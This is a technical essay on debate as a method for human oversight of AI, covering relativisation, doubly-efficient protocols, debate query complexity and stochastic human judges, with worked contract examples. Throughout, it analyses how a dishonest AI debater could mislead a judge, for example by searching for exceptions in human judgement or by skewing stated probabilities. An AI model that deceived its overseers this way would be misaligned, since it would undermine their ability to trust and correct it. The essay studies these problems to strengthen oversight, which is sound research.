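The proof that debate reaches PSPACE turns a problem into a formula with alternating $\exists$ and $\forall$ moves. Fortnow shows that this also works with an oracle. The formula may contain terms such as $O(x,y,z)$, which are true if the oracle answers yes to the string $xyz$. Deciding whether such formulas are true is as hard as any problem in $PSPACE^O$. The debaters choose the variables' values as before, and at the end the judge substitutes them and asks the oracle about the remaining terms. Every value is 0 or 1, so the judge only asks about real cases.

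The halving argument also works with an oracle. If the machine queries the oracle at the disputed step, the snapshot contains the query, and the judge sends it to the oracle and compares the answer with A's claim.

The converse holds too, because the machine that works out who wins a debate can pass the judge's queries on to the oracle. So debate can decide exactly the problems in $PSPACE^O$, for every oracle $O$. Cross-examination also still extends debate to NEXP, because it relies on the opponent rather than on algebra to find a contradiction.

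### Must a result relativise to be useful for AI safety?

Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, as claiming that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The argument for this claim has four premises:

1. The judge is a person, or a procedure that relies on people's answers.
2. One can put questions to a person, but one cannot write the person down as a circuit or ask for answers at points that describe no real case.
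3. A proof system for such a judge can therefore use nothing but questions and answers.
4. A proof system that uses nothing but questions and answers works whatever the answers are, and so it works for every oracle.

The team presents the claim as a heuristic. It does not apply where the judge can be a program, such as software that checks formal mathematical proofs, because the algebraic methods are available there.

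Premise 4 is the weak point. A proof system that uses only questions and answers can still rely on the answers following a pattern. Suppose the 1,000 questions are whether a lawyer would accept a late-payment penalty of £1, £2 and so on up to £1,000, and suppose a lawyer who rejects one penalty also rejects every higher one. A lone prover claims that the lawyer accepts everything up to £412. The judge asks about £412 and £413, hears yes and then no, and knows that exactly 412 of the answers are yes. The judge has found the parity of 1,000 judgements with two queries and no opposing prover. The same protocol fails badly with a random oracle, because its answers don't follow this pattern.

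The argument therefore needs a further premise, that human judgement has no structure a proof system could use. There is a good case against this premise. Human judgement is plainly not random. Debate depends on this, because the debaters have to predict what a human rater would say, and nobody can predict a random oracle. If AI systems can learn human judgement from a limited number of examples, it must have a lot of structure. Chen and colleagues construct a single-prover system for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, and describe it as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model can learn.

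Complexity theorists also warn against drawing broad conclusions from random-oracle results. IP = PSPACE is true even though it fails for almost all oracles, and Chang and colleagues conclude that such a failure should not discourage anyone from trying to prove a statement without an oracle. Fortnow argues against drawing any conclusions from random-oracle results. These warnings concern computations without an oracle, whereas a human judge is part of the problem to be solved. Still, a theorem about almost all oracles may not hold for the particular oracle that human judges provide.

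A dishonest prover will look for the exceptions to any pattern. Suppose the lawyer accepts every penalty up to £412 except £300, which would trigger a tax rule. Then 411 of the answers are yes, so the parity inferred from the pattern is wrong, and the judge's two queries don't reveal the error. Or suppose a model predicts lawyers' answers correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. It will be wrong about two clauses in a typical contract of 2,000, and a prover can search for drafts in which those two matter. A useful pattern must hold in every case a prover could find, and success on typical cases is weak evidence that it does.

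So "must" is too strong, but the heuristic rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a non-relativising method. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* expresses the hope that debate protocols will provide guarantees for AI training under clearly stated assumptions, as cryptographic protocols do for computer security. Anyone using a non-relativising method would have to state which regularity in human judgement it needs, and give reasons to believe that the regularity survives a deliberate search for exceptions.

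The heuristic also does not require choosing debate. Chen and colleagues' other approach is a single-prover system that works with any oracle, but only for computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. It therefore meets the demand to relativise without assuming anything about how people judge.

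## The length of the transcript and how much of it the judge reads

Debate can decide every problem in $PSPACE^O$, but the proof allows the honest debater unlimited computing time. In a computation of $2^{100}$ steps, the honest debater has to state what the memory contains at the halfway point, which no machine will ever reach. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a protocol could meet the older definition even if an honest language model could win only by trying every possible solution, which would make the protocol useless for training.

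They therefore describe a debate by three numbers: the honest debaters' running time, the judge's running time, and the number of queries the judge makes. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debaters need only polynomial time, the judge's time grows no faster than the length of the input and of a single query, and the judge makes few queries, ideally a constant number. The dishonest debater has no time limit. The name "doubly efficient" comes from research on delegation, where a customer pays an untrusted server to run a long program and wants to check the result in far less time than the program takes.

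### What a transcript records

The transcript of a computation with $T$ steps is a string $y$ of $T$ bits. The machine $M$ writes the bit $y_t$ at step $t$, and the last bit, $y_T$, is its output. The transcript also includes the oracle's answers to $M$'s queries. For a language model that follows instructions in English, the transcript is the text it produces.

Each step depends on only part of the transcript before it. The relevant coordinates of step $t$, written $I(t)$, are the positions in the transcript that $M$ reads to compute $y_t$. $M$ reads a few bits for an ordinary step and the whole $l$-bit query for a step that queries the oracle.

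Suppose a contract has four clauses and the lawyer would reject only clause 3. $M$ makes one query about each clause and then combines the answers in pairs, writing 1 only if both are 1. A dishonest debater A claims that the contract is sound.

| Step | What $M$ does | True transcript | A's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | asks about clause 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | asks about clause 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | asks about clause 3 | 0 | 1 |
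| 4 | asks about clause 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | combines steps 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | combines steps 3 and 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | combines steps 5 and 6 | 0 | 1 |

A's transcript differs from the true one at steps 3, 6 and 7, but only step 3 is faulty, meaning that its bit is wrong *given the bits it reads*. At step 7, A has correctly combined two 1s into a 1. If the opponent B objects to step 7, the judge will find nothing wrong and A will win, so B has to name step 3.

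### Halving the disputed stretch

The debaters can find a faulty step by repeated halving, as in the proof that debate reaches PSPACE: A states a midpoint, B picks the half to dispute, and the judge checks the single step that remains. The judge also checks that every snapshot has a valid form. (The rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues printed in 2023 swap the two cases after B's choice, so that the debate would continue in the half B did not dispute. The proof requires the order given here.)

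If A's claim is true, A can state the real midpoint every time and the final step passes. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint A states, so B can steer the debate to a false final step. Let $S$ be the amount of memory $M$ uses, in bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem $M$ decides in $T$ steps:

- the honest debater needs time $O(T \log T)$;
- the judge needs time $O(S \log T)$;
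- the judge makes $O(1)$ queries.

The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant multiple of", and logarithms here are base 2. The judge always reaches the right verdict, so completeness is 1 and soundness is 0.

Suppose a contract has 100 clauses, each about 1,000 characters or 8,000 bits long. $M$ has to write out 800,000 bits to put every clause to the lawyer, so with some bookkeeping the review takes about a million steps, say $T = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. At ten minutes per clause, a full review would take the lawyer almost 17 hours. The debate takes 20 rounds, and the lawyer reads at most one clause.

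A only has to run $M$ once, keep a record and look up the midpoints. B reruns the disputed stretch each time, but the stretch keeps shrinking, so B's total stays below $2^{21}$ steps. The extra factor of $\log T$ accounts for keeping track of positions, since naming one step among a million takes 20 bits.

How much the judge must read depends on $S$. If the contract is on a separate read-only tape, the memory only has to hold the clause under review, its number, and whether any clause has failed so far. That might take 10,000 bits, so the judge reads 20 snapshots totaling 200,000 bits. But if $M$ keeps the whole contract in its memory, each snapshot has at least 800,000 bits and the judge reads at least 16 million, about 15 times as many as the transcript contains. Software can do this reading, so the lawyer still spends ten minutes. But halving saves the judge work only when the memory is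 much smaller than the transcript.

When the computation doesn't use an oracle, a single prover can do something similar. In the best single-prover method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, the judge's time is proportional to $S^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nobody knows whether time proportional to $S$ would be enough. That method builds on the PCP theorem, so it doesn't work when the computation consults a human judge.

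### Writing everything down and checking one step

In a debate with cross-examination, the judge no longer has to read everything the debaters write. This allows a much simpler protocol:

1. A writes out the whole transcript, $a$.
2. B names a step $t$ and its relevant coordinates $I(t)$.
3. The judge reads only those bits and $a_t$, and checks whether $a_t$ follows from them, with a query to the oracle if necessary. If it does, A wins. If it doesn't, B wins.

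If the claim is true, A writes the true transcript and every step passes. If the claim is false, A's transcript must still end in a 1, while the true transcript ends in a 0, so the two differ somewhere. B runs $M$ and finds the first difference. All of A's earlier bits are correct, so the step there reads correct bits but gives a wrong result, and it fails the check. A cannot write a false transcript without such a step, however much computing power it has.

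The honest debaters again need time $O(T \log T)$, and the judge makes at most one query. But the judge's time is now $O(l \log T)$, which does not depend on how much memory $M$ uses. In the contract example, the judge reads one clause of 8,000 bits. The bound also allows 20 bits for each bit's position, or 160,000 bits in total, although the start and end positions are enough if the bits are contiguous. Doubling the length of the review adds one bit to each position and no human work.

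Cross-examination also allows the parties to question separate copies of a debater, but this protocol doesn't need the copies. A writes down all its answers before B objects, so A cannot adapt them to the objection. Separate copies become useful when the transcript is too long to write, or when the debaters have to produce random numbers that neither can control, as in the protocol for noisy judges.

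Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the results for a deterministic oracle as a warm-up, closely related to classical results in complexity theory, and the halving trick is indeed decades old. They usefully add a separate count of how often human judgement is needed, which stays constant however long the computation is. They also bound the computation the honest debater needs, which addresses the worry that limited computing power would favour the dishonest debater.

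The protocol rewards a correct process as well as a correct answer. A debater who reaches the right conclusion but makes a mistake at step 500,000 loses if B identifies that step.

### When the debater also proposes the solution

So far, the debates have been about a contract or plan that everyone already knew. In the version with a witness, A first proposes a solution $w$, and the debaters then argue over whether $M$ accepts it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem in $NP^O$ has such a debate, in which the judge runs in time $O(l \log T)$ and makes a constant number of queries, where $T$ is the time $M$ needs to check a witness.

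Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher might supply a plan: search the literature, leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. The plan is then $M$, and the oracle judges whether a flaw is "clear".

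If the researcher supplies only the question, the AI system has to write the plan and a step-by-step justification for it. Together these are the witness, and $M$ consists of two instructions: check that each step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then carry out the plan. B can dispute the justification for leaving out shorter trials just as it can dispute the decision to leave out a particular study, and in both cases the human judge considers one item.

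B can refute any unacceptable plan A proposes, whether or not an acceptable one exists, because the debate is about A's plan. But the time limit applies only to an honest debater who already has a good $w$. The theorem does not limit the time needed to find one, and for some problems the search may be infeasible. If A cannot find a good contract for a brief that has one, the debate cannot establish that the brief is achievable.

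### Counting the bits a judge must read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how little of a debate a judge can read and still decide correctly. Let $f$ be a function that takes $n$ bits and returns 0 or 1. A argues that $f(x) = 1$ and B that $f(x) = 0$. Both see $x$ and have unlimited computing power, and they alternate messages $a_1, b_1, \ldots, a_k, b_k$. The judge $V$ reads $\ell$ bits, which can come from the messages or from $x$ itself, and can choose each position based on the bits read so far. The debate works if, for every $x$,

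$$f(x) = 1 \iff \exists a_1 \forall b_1 \cdots \exists a_k \forall b_k:\ V(x, a, b) = 1.$$

The debate query complexity of $f$, written $DQC(f)$, is the smallest $\ell$ for which such a debate exists. The length of the debate doesn't count toward this number. The "queries" are bits that the judge reads, not questions to an oracle.

A judge who reads $\ell$ bits has one choice for the first position, at most two for the second, at most four for the third, and so on, for a total of at most $2^\ell - 1$ positions across all possible debates. If every bit of $x$ can affect the answer, all $n$ input positions must be among them, so the judge must read at least $\log n$ bits. For a million-bit input, that is at least 20 bits.

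For the upper bound, write $f$ as a circuit, a network of gates that each compute one bit from two others. A states the output of every gate, and B names one gate. The judge reads the following:

- the number of the gate, which takes $\log s$ bits if the circuit has $s$ gates;
- the output A stated for it;
- its two inputs.

If the gate's output is wrong, A loses. B can also name the final gate if A's output for it is 0. So $DQC(f) \le \log s + 3$. For a circuit of $2^{40}$ gates, about a trillion, the judge reads 43 bits, while A has to write about 137 gigabytes.

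The two bounds are close for the parity of a million bits. A circuit of 999,999 gates computes it if each gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ, so the judge needs to read between 20 and 23 bits.

A different game suits shallow circuits. The debaters trace a path from the circuit's output back to one of its input bits. At a gate that needs only one of its inputs to be 1, A chooses which input to follow, and at a gate that needs both, B chooses. The judge reads the path and the input bit at its end, one bit more than the circuit's depth. But a circuit with 1,000 input bits and a million gates could be 1,000 gates deep, and this game would then take 1,001 bits, while naming a faulty gate takes 23.

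#### Why logarithmically many bits are enough

The central theorem of the 2026 paper is that the functions with $DQC(f) \le O(\log n)$ are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the machine may use a polynomially long advice string that must be the same for all inputs of a given length.

Any problem in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, who may have to read the whole transcript. After such a debate, A can write out the judge's computation gate by gate, and B can name a faulty gate. A new judge then reads only what is needed to check that gate. If the old judge's circuit has $n^3$ gates, the new judge reads $3 \log n + 3$ bits. Repeating this on the new judge achieves nothing, because the judge would still have to read the number of a gate.

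In the other direction, a judge who reads $c \log n$ bits could ever read fewer than $n^c$ different positions in the transcript. The debaters can skip any round the judge never reads. The honest debater imagines a reply from the opponent and continues from there, which is safe because the opponent might have given that reply. This leaves a debate of polynomial length. The advice is a polynomial-size table that lists which bit the judge reads next and the final verdict.

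Letting the judge toss coins barely reduces how much the judge must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in the same paper that a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still has to read at least about $\log n - 3$ bits. In the 1995 model, a busy voter catches only a few bits of a debate, a result that Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, states for a voter who uses $O(\log n)$ random bits. The two results are compatible because the voter reads the input for free, whereas debate query complexity counts every bit of the input that the judge reads.

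*Debate is efficient with your time* slightly overstates its practical claim that, for a million-bit input, the judge needs to read only around 20 bits, however complex the problem is. Twenty bits is the minimum for any function that depends on its whole input, but the general upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit. For a circuit with $n^3$ gates, that bound is 63 bits. This is still very little to read, but the number does depend on the problem.

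#### A link to an old open question

Proving that the judge must read at least $\log n + 6$ bits for a particular problem in NP, only six more than the minimum, would be a breakthrough. Because $DQC(f) \le \log s + 3$, every circuit for that problem would need at least $2^{\log n + 3} = 8n$ gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about $5n$, and complexity theorists have tried for decades to improve on it.

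Some problems in NP may still require the judge to read many more bits, but nobody knows how to prove it. Most functions of $n$ bits do require the judge to read almost $n$ bits, because there are far more functions than judges who read fewer. But this counting argument does not identify any of these functions.

### Whether these bits are human judgements

The circuit model involves no human judgement. Of the 43 bits, 40 identify a gate and the other three are looked up in a four-row table. A simple program could do all of this, so a small $DQC(f)$ does not directly mean that few human judgements are needed. The 2026 paper presents $DQC(f)$ as a measure of how much human oversight is needed, but lists the effect of adding a human oracle among its open problems.

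We can add human judgement with a new type of gate, whose $l$ inputs are the text of a question and whose output is the lawyer's answer. A states all the outputs as before and B names one. If B names a lawyer gate, the judge reads the gate's number, A's stated answer and the text of the question, then asks the lawyer the question. The judge therefore reads $\log s + l + 1$ bits and makes one query. For $2^{40}$ gates and a clause of 8,000 bits, the total is 8,041 bits.

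The argument that one faulty step is enough therefore works for any oracle, but the equality between PSPACE/poly and $O(\log n)$ bits does not hold for every oracle if the text of the question counts toward the bits read. Consider the problem "would the lawyer accept this clause?" for a clause of $n$ bits. A machine decides it with one query, but a judge who reads only $O(\log n)$ bits cannot read the clause. If the oracle is random, the debaters cannot make up for this, because there are $2^n$ independent answers and the judge can distinguish only a polynomial number of cases. If the judge may tell the lawyer where to find the clause, and the lawyer's reading doesn't count, the judge again needs only $O(\log n)$ bits plus one query.

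The number of queries therefore matters more for human time than the number of bits, although counting queries gives the same weight to a clause that takes a lawyer a day as to one that takes ten minutes.

The 2026 proof also requires A to write out the judge's computation gate by gate, so the debaters must know how the judge works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges, such as large language models, as another open problem. The doubly-efficient protocols avoid this problem by treating each human judgement as a single step, so the debaters don't need to know how the human reaches it.

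### A record that people could have checked in full

The doubly-efficient theorems cover only computations that a person could have verified by reading the whole transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and limitation. A debate can save people almost all of that reading, but it cannot verify a conclusion that has no such transcript.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some computations cannot be broken down into steps that people can judge. It responds with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so under this hypothesis the human way of doing something is at most polynomially slower than the AI's way.

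They add that the slowdown could still be too large to be practical. If it raised the number of steps to the hundredth power, ten steps for the AI system would become $10^{100}$ steps in the version that people can judge. The human would still answer only one query, but A would have to write all those steps before B could object to one. They give the example of a model that learned efficient shortcuts from its training data, where a justification that people can check might be about as long as the data set. A commenter on the post thought that "I learnt this from many relevant examples in the training data" would be a central type of argument. The debaters could expand only the disputed part of a short AI argument, but this fails if neither of them knows where the error is.

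The thesis is also a weaker reply than it looks. It implies that people could follow the AI system's computation in small steps, but those steps might be multiplications inside a neural network. A lawyer with a calculator could check every one and confirm that the network output "this contract is sound" without learning whether the contract is sound. A useful transcript has to give *reasons* that people accept, and the thesis doesn't guarantee that such a transcript exists at any length.

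### Steps that make sense on their own

The judge sees only what the disputed step reads. If the question at a step is "is this conclusion convincing, given everything above?", the query contains nearly the whole transcript, so $l$ is close to $T$ and the judge saves almost no reading. The judge can read much less than the whole transcript only if people can judge each step from a short extract.

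The judge does not have to know whether the earlier statements in the extract are true, because B could have objected to a false one instead, but must understand them in the same way at every step. Suppose one step concludes that a supplier's ten-day delay is not "substantial", and a much later step relies on the client's right to terminate after any "substantial" delay. A lawyer who sees the two steps separately might accept both, with a different threshold in mind each time. B could not then name a faulty step, because no single step is faulty.

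*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* takes a real example of this danger from Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. Moses put a few key phrases in those laws that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who voted for the laws did not notice. Debate is meant to set an equally skilled opponent against such a drafter. But under these rules the opponent can name only one step, so the instructions in $M$ must bring the dangerous phrases together in one query.

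With debate, such instructions take little human time. For a contract of 2,000 clauses, $M$ could check whether any *three* clauses are harmful in combination. That is about 1.33 billion questions, far too many for any group of lawyers, but B names one combination and a lawyer looks at only those three clauses. The debaters still have to predict the answers to all 1.33 billion questions.

Some experimental evidence suggests that judges can work from extracts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) in which debaters could read a long article but the judge saw only short quotations from it. They report that debate helped judges supervise the debaters on questions about the text. Reading comprehension is a favourable case, though, because a single passage can often settle a question about a text. One open question in the 2026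 paper is whether debates between language models need only logarithmically many bits.

### What happens when the debaters predict wrongly

The proofs assume perfect predictions of the judge's answers, and how much an error matters depends on the computation. If a contract is sound, A's correct transcript contains only yeses, so A can write it without predicting any particular answer. But in the caffeine example, A has to predict for each study whether a human judge would find a clear flaw. If there are 200 studies and A is right about each one 99 per cent of the time, independently, all 200 predictions will be right only about 13 per cent of the time.

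Including one doubtful study may hardly change the estimated effect of caffeine. But in the deterministic protocol, a strong opponent can name that study and win, even if A's overall conclusion is correct. In the protocol for noisy judges, A states a probability for each answer, and a small error in that probability does not make A lose the debate.

When A is dishonest, wrong predictions can make B lose, either because B overlooks a real flaw or because B sees flaws where there are none. Suppose one of the 1.33 billion combinations is harmful, and B misjudges one harmless combination in a thousand. About 1.3 million harmless combinations will then look harmful to B, who can name only one. Unless B is much more confident about the real flaw than about the false alarms, B will probably name the wrong combination and lose. Giving B ten attempts would require up to ten human judgements per debate,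 and would help little with a million false alarms.

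## Random noise in human judgement

In a deterministic debate, the judge settles a dispute by checking one step with one correct answer. But lawyers disagree, and if 60 per cent of them would accept clause 7 of a contract, neither yes nor no is a faulty entry in A's transcript. In a contract with 20 such clauses, a dishonest A can exploit this by writing yes for all of them. If 20 lawyers each judged a different clause, they would all say yes only about once in 27,000 times. Yet B has no faulty step to name, and a lawyer who checks any one clause will probably agree with A.

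Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also study a stochastic oracle, whose answer to each query is an independent random draw. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they describe the draw as picking a random person and asking for that person's judgement. They point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback already treats people's ratings this way. Independence is a strong assumption, since lawyers who learned from the same textbooks may make the same mistakes.

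With a stochastic oracle, even a complete review might end differently if repeated. As with $MA^O$, the correct answer is yes if $M$ outputs 1 with probability above $\frac{2}{3}$, and no if that probability is below $\frac{1}{3}$. The model doesn't cover inputs in between.

### How small errors add up

A natural fix is to have A state a probability for each answer, so that B can object when a probability is wrong. But in a long computation, tiny errors can change the verdict.

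Suppose a contract has 2,000 clauses, a lawyer accepts each one with probability 0.9994, and $M$ outputs 1 only if all 2,000 answers are yes. This happens with probability $0.9994^{2000}$, or about 30 per cent, so the correct answer is no. If A claims that lawyers always accept every clause, it exaggerates each probability by only 0.0006, but the final probability rises to 100 per cent. To expose the lie by checking one disputed clause, a judge would need about 1,700 lawyers' opinions, on average, before one of them refused it, which is almost as many as a review of the whole contract takes. In general, errors of order $1/T$ in the oracle's probabilities can change the final probability by a constant amount over $T$ steps.

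Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by restricting the computation. A machine $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at the oracle $O$ if, for every input $x$ and every other oracle $O'$,

$$\left|\Pr[M^{O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}(x)=1]\right| \;<\; K\cdot \sup_z \left|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\right|.$$

The supremum on the right is the largest difference between the two oracles on any question. If no oracle probability changes by more than $\delta$, the probability that $M$ outputs 1 changes by less than $K\delta$. When $K$ is small, small errors in the oracle have little effect on this probability.

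If $M$ asks one question and outputs the answer, its output probability changes by exactly as much as the oracle's, so $K$ is about 1 (slightly more, because the inequality is strict).

If $M$ needs $N$ yes answers to return a yes verdict, and each answer is practically certain to be yes, then lowering each answer's probability of being yes by $\delta$ reduces the chance of a yes verdict from 1 to $(1-\delta)^N$. For small $\delta$ this is about $1-N\delta$, so $K$ is about $N$.

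Now let $M$ take a majority vote of $N$ answers, with $N$ odd. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, an answer decides the result only when the other $N-1$ tie, which happens with probability about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$. Any of the $N$ answers could be decisive, so $K$ is about $N\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$, or $0.8\sqrt{N}$. For 101 answers, $K$ is about 8.

If 90 per cent of people say yes and $N$ is large, a small shift has almost no effect on the majority. $K$ is still not zero, because the definition also compares $O$ with distant oracles. A shift of slightly more than 0.4 lowers support below one half and reverses the verdict. The output then changes by nearly 1, so $K$ is about $1/0.4 = 2.5$.

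No computation of $T$ steps needs a $K$ much larger than $T$, since each step can contribute at most one shift of $\delta$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the restriction by comparing two statistics about a population. The mean of its yes-or-no answers hardly changes if a few answers are wrong, but one wrong answer reverses the parity. Any real estimate of how people would answer has small errors, so they consider it almost meaningless to ask for a result that such errors can overturn. This is convincing for parity, which people have little reason to want, but less convincing for whether every clause of a contract is sound. That question is the paper's motivating example, and in its simplest form it has a $K$ of about $N$.

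### The protocol

A claims that $M$ outputs 1 with probability at least $\frac{2}{3}$, and B disputes this. Let $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$, that is, $150K$ rounded up. The debaters go through the $T$ steps of the computation in order. At step $t$:

1. A states a probability $\hat p_t$ that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that the step reads.
2. The debaters each contribute a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum, which gives $z_t$.
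3. A writes a 1 if $z_t \le \hat p_t$, and a 0 otherwise.
4. B may stop the debate and dispute $\hat p_t$.

If B stops the debate over an oracle query, the judge asks people that question $r = 192d^2\ln 100$ times. A wins if the fraction of yes answers differs from $\hat p_t$ by less than $\frac{1}{4d}$, and otherwise B wins. If B stops the debate over an ordinary step, the judge carries out that step without asking anyone. If B never stops the debate, the verdict is the last bit A wrote.

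Suppose A says that lawyers accept clause 7 with probability 0.75, and A's random number is 0.62 and B's is 0.91. They sum to 1.53, so $z_t$ is the fractional part, 0.53. This is below 0.75, so A writes a yes. If A knew B's number in advance and wanted a no, A could choose 0.9 to make $z_t$ 0.81. Cross-examination prevents this by taking the numbers from separate copies of the debaters, neither of which can see the other's number. $z_t$ is then uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is.

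This solves the problem of the 20 doubtful clauses, because A must state 0.6 for each of them or risk a challenge, and random draws then determine which answers are yes.

B may wait to see the bit before deciding whether to stop the debate, so a dishonest B could stop whenever the draw favours A. But the judge tests only the probability A stated, so if it was accurate, A wins the dispute at least 98 per cent of the time.

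In the caffeine example, A might estimate a $\frac{3}{4}$ probability that a human rater would find a particular study clearly flawed. If B objects, human raters judge the study, and A wins if the share who find it clearly flawed is close enough to $\frac{3}{4}$. If B accepts the estimate, a random draw excludes the study with probability $\frac{3}{4}$, so two honest debates may include different studies. A claims only that the whole procedure would support the conclusion at least two times out of three.

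### Why the honest side has the advantage

Theorem 6.2 of the 2023 paper states that this protocol decides any problem that a $K$-Lipschitz machine decides in $T$ steps, with completeness $\frac{3}{5}$ and soundness $\frac{2}{5}$. The proof replaces the true oracle, one step at a time, with a nearby oracle that matches what A said.

Take the case where the claim is false and B is honest. B makes its own estimate of each probability by sampling its prediction of human answers, and stops the debate if A's figure differs from the estimate by $\frac{1}{2d}$ or more. With $K = 1$ and $d = 150$, that threshold is $\frac{1}{300}$. What happens next depends on how far A's figure is from the truth:

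- If A is off by less than $\frac{1}{400}$, B stops the debate with probability below $\frac{1}{50T}$. Over all $T$ steps, the chance of such a mistaken challenge is at most $\frac{1}{50}$.
- If A is off by $\frac{1}{200}$ or more, B almost certainly stops the debate, and the judge then decides for B at least 98 per cent of the time.
- If A is off by an amount in between, B may or may not object. B will probably win if it does, and the error is small enough to tolerate if it doesn't.

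A can therefore get away only with errors smaller than $\frac{1}{d}$. We now work backwards from the last step. Suppose the debate from step $t+1$ onwards behaves like $M$ with some oracle $O_t$ that is within $\frac{1}{d}$ of the true one. At step $t$, A writes a 1 with probability exactly $\hat p_t$. Let $O_{t-1}$ be the same as $O_t$, except that it answers 1 to the question at step $t$ with probability $\hat p_t$. Then the debate from step $t$ onwards behaves like $M$ with $O_{t-1}$, which is also within $\frac{1}{d}$ of the true oracle.

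At the start of the debate, a single nearby oracle thus stands in for everything A says. The Lipschitz condition limits the effect of this replacement to $\frac{K}{d}$, which is at most $\frac{1}{150}$. The proof allows another $\frac{1}{50}$ for mistaken challenges and $\frac{1}{25}$ for justified ones that fail. So A wins with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{150}+\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{25}=\frac{2}{5}.$$

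The same method shows that an honest A with a true claim wins with probability of about 0.63, which is above $\frac{3}{5}$.

### When the same question comes up twice

The printed proof has a gap. The replacement oracle can have only one probability for each question, but A can state a different probability each time $M$ repeats a question.

Suppose exactly half of all lawyers would answer yes to a question. $M$ asks it a million times and outputs 1 if the first 500,000 answers contain at least 263 more yeses than the last 500,000. The chance of this is about 30 per cent, so the correct answer is no. Any change in the share of lawyers who say yes affects both halves equally, and $K$ is below 1, so we can use $d = 150$. Let A state $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{600}$ throughout the first half and $\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{600}$ throughout the second. Both figures are too close to the truth for B to object.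 But the first half then contains 1,667 more yeses than the second on average, and A wins more than 99 per cent of the time, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 40 per cent.

One can fix this by numbering the questions, so that no two are identical, and letting $O'$ in the Lipschitz condition treat them differently. $K$ then rises to about 800 in this example, and the theorem correctly gives no saving. The problem does not affect majority votes or computations that need every answer to be yes. In those cases, A gains most by exaggerating every answer in the same direction, which a single oracle can represent.

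Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Irving (2023) posted the protocol's code when he announced this in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. At each step, the code gives every party the full list of bits written so far, so no two steps have the same input. This appears to avoid the problem with repeated questions.

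The Lean version differs from the paper in other ways. An outside source supplies the random draw, and B must accept or reject A's probability before the draw. According to its documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, it measures running time only in oracle queries. It also lets the Lipschitz constant $K$ depend on the input, whereas the paper requires one $K$ for all inputs. This makes the theorem slightly stronger, because a contract that lawyers agree on no longer needs a large $K$ just because they disagree about other contracts.

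The announcement lists both completeness and soundness as $\frac{3}{5}$. Irving explained that these are probabilities of success and only need to exceed one half. In the Lean version, soundness measures how often the honest side wins when the claim is false, so its value of $\frac{3}{5}$ means the same as the paper's $\frac{2}{5}$.

### What the bounds promise

The theorem gives the following bounds, where $l$ is the length of a query:

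- the honest debaters need time $O(K^2\,T\log T)$;
- the judge needs time $O(K^2 + l\log T)$;
- the judge makes $O(K^2)$ queries.

The $K^2$ is there because it takes about $K^2$ samples to notice errors of about $\frac{1}{K}$ in a probability. The debaters' time has a factor of $\log T$ partly because they have to estimate $T$ probabilities without a serious mistake in any of them.

Running $M$ directly with real people takes at most $T$ queries, so the debate saves human work only if $K^2$ is much smaller than $T$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write this condition as $K = o(\sqrt{T})$, meaning that $K/\sqrt{T}$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. They consider a constant $K$ the most interesting case, because the number of human judgements then doesn't depend on the length of the computation.

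A close majority vote is a borderline case, because its $K$ is about $0.8\sqrt{N}$, so $K^2$ is about $0.64N$ and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of votes. If all $N$ answers must be yes, $K^2$ is about $N^2$, and the bound is higher than the $N$ queries needed to ask everybody.

Theorem 7.2 gives the same bounds for problems in $MA^O$, where A first proposes a witness and the debaters then run this protocol on it.

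### Putting numbers into "constant"

For $K = 1$, the published constants give $d = 150$. The judge then accepts A's figure only if it is within $\frac{1}{600}$ of the observed share of yeses. The number of samples for one disputed question is

$$r = 192\cdot 150^2\cdot\ln 100 \approx 19.9 \text{ million}.$$

The paper does not work out this figure, which follows from its formulas by arithmetic. If each answer takes a lawyer ten minutes, one dispute takes 3.3 million hours, compared with 333 hours for asking one lawyer about each of 2,000 clauses. For other values of $K$, the number grows with $K^2$:

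| Computation | $K$ | Samples for one dispute | Queries when run directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 1 | 20 million | 1 |
| Majority of 2,001, with 90% yes | 2.3 | over 100 million | 2,001 |
| Majority of 2,001, evenly split | 36 | 25 billion | 2,001 |
| All of 2,001 must be yes | 2,001 | 80 trillion | 2,001 |

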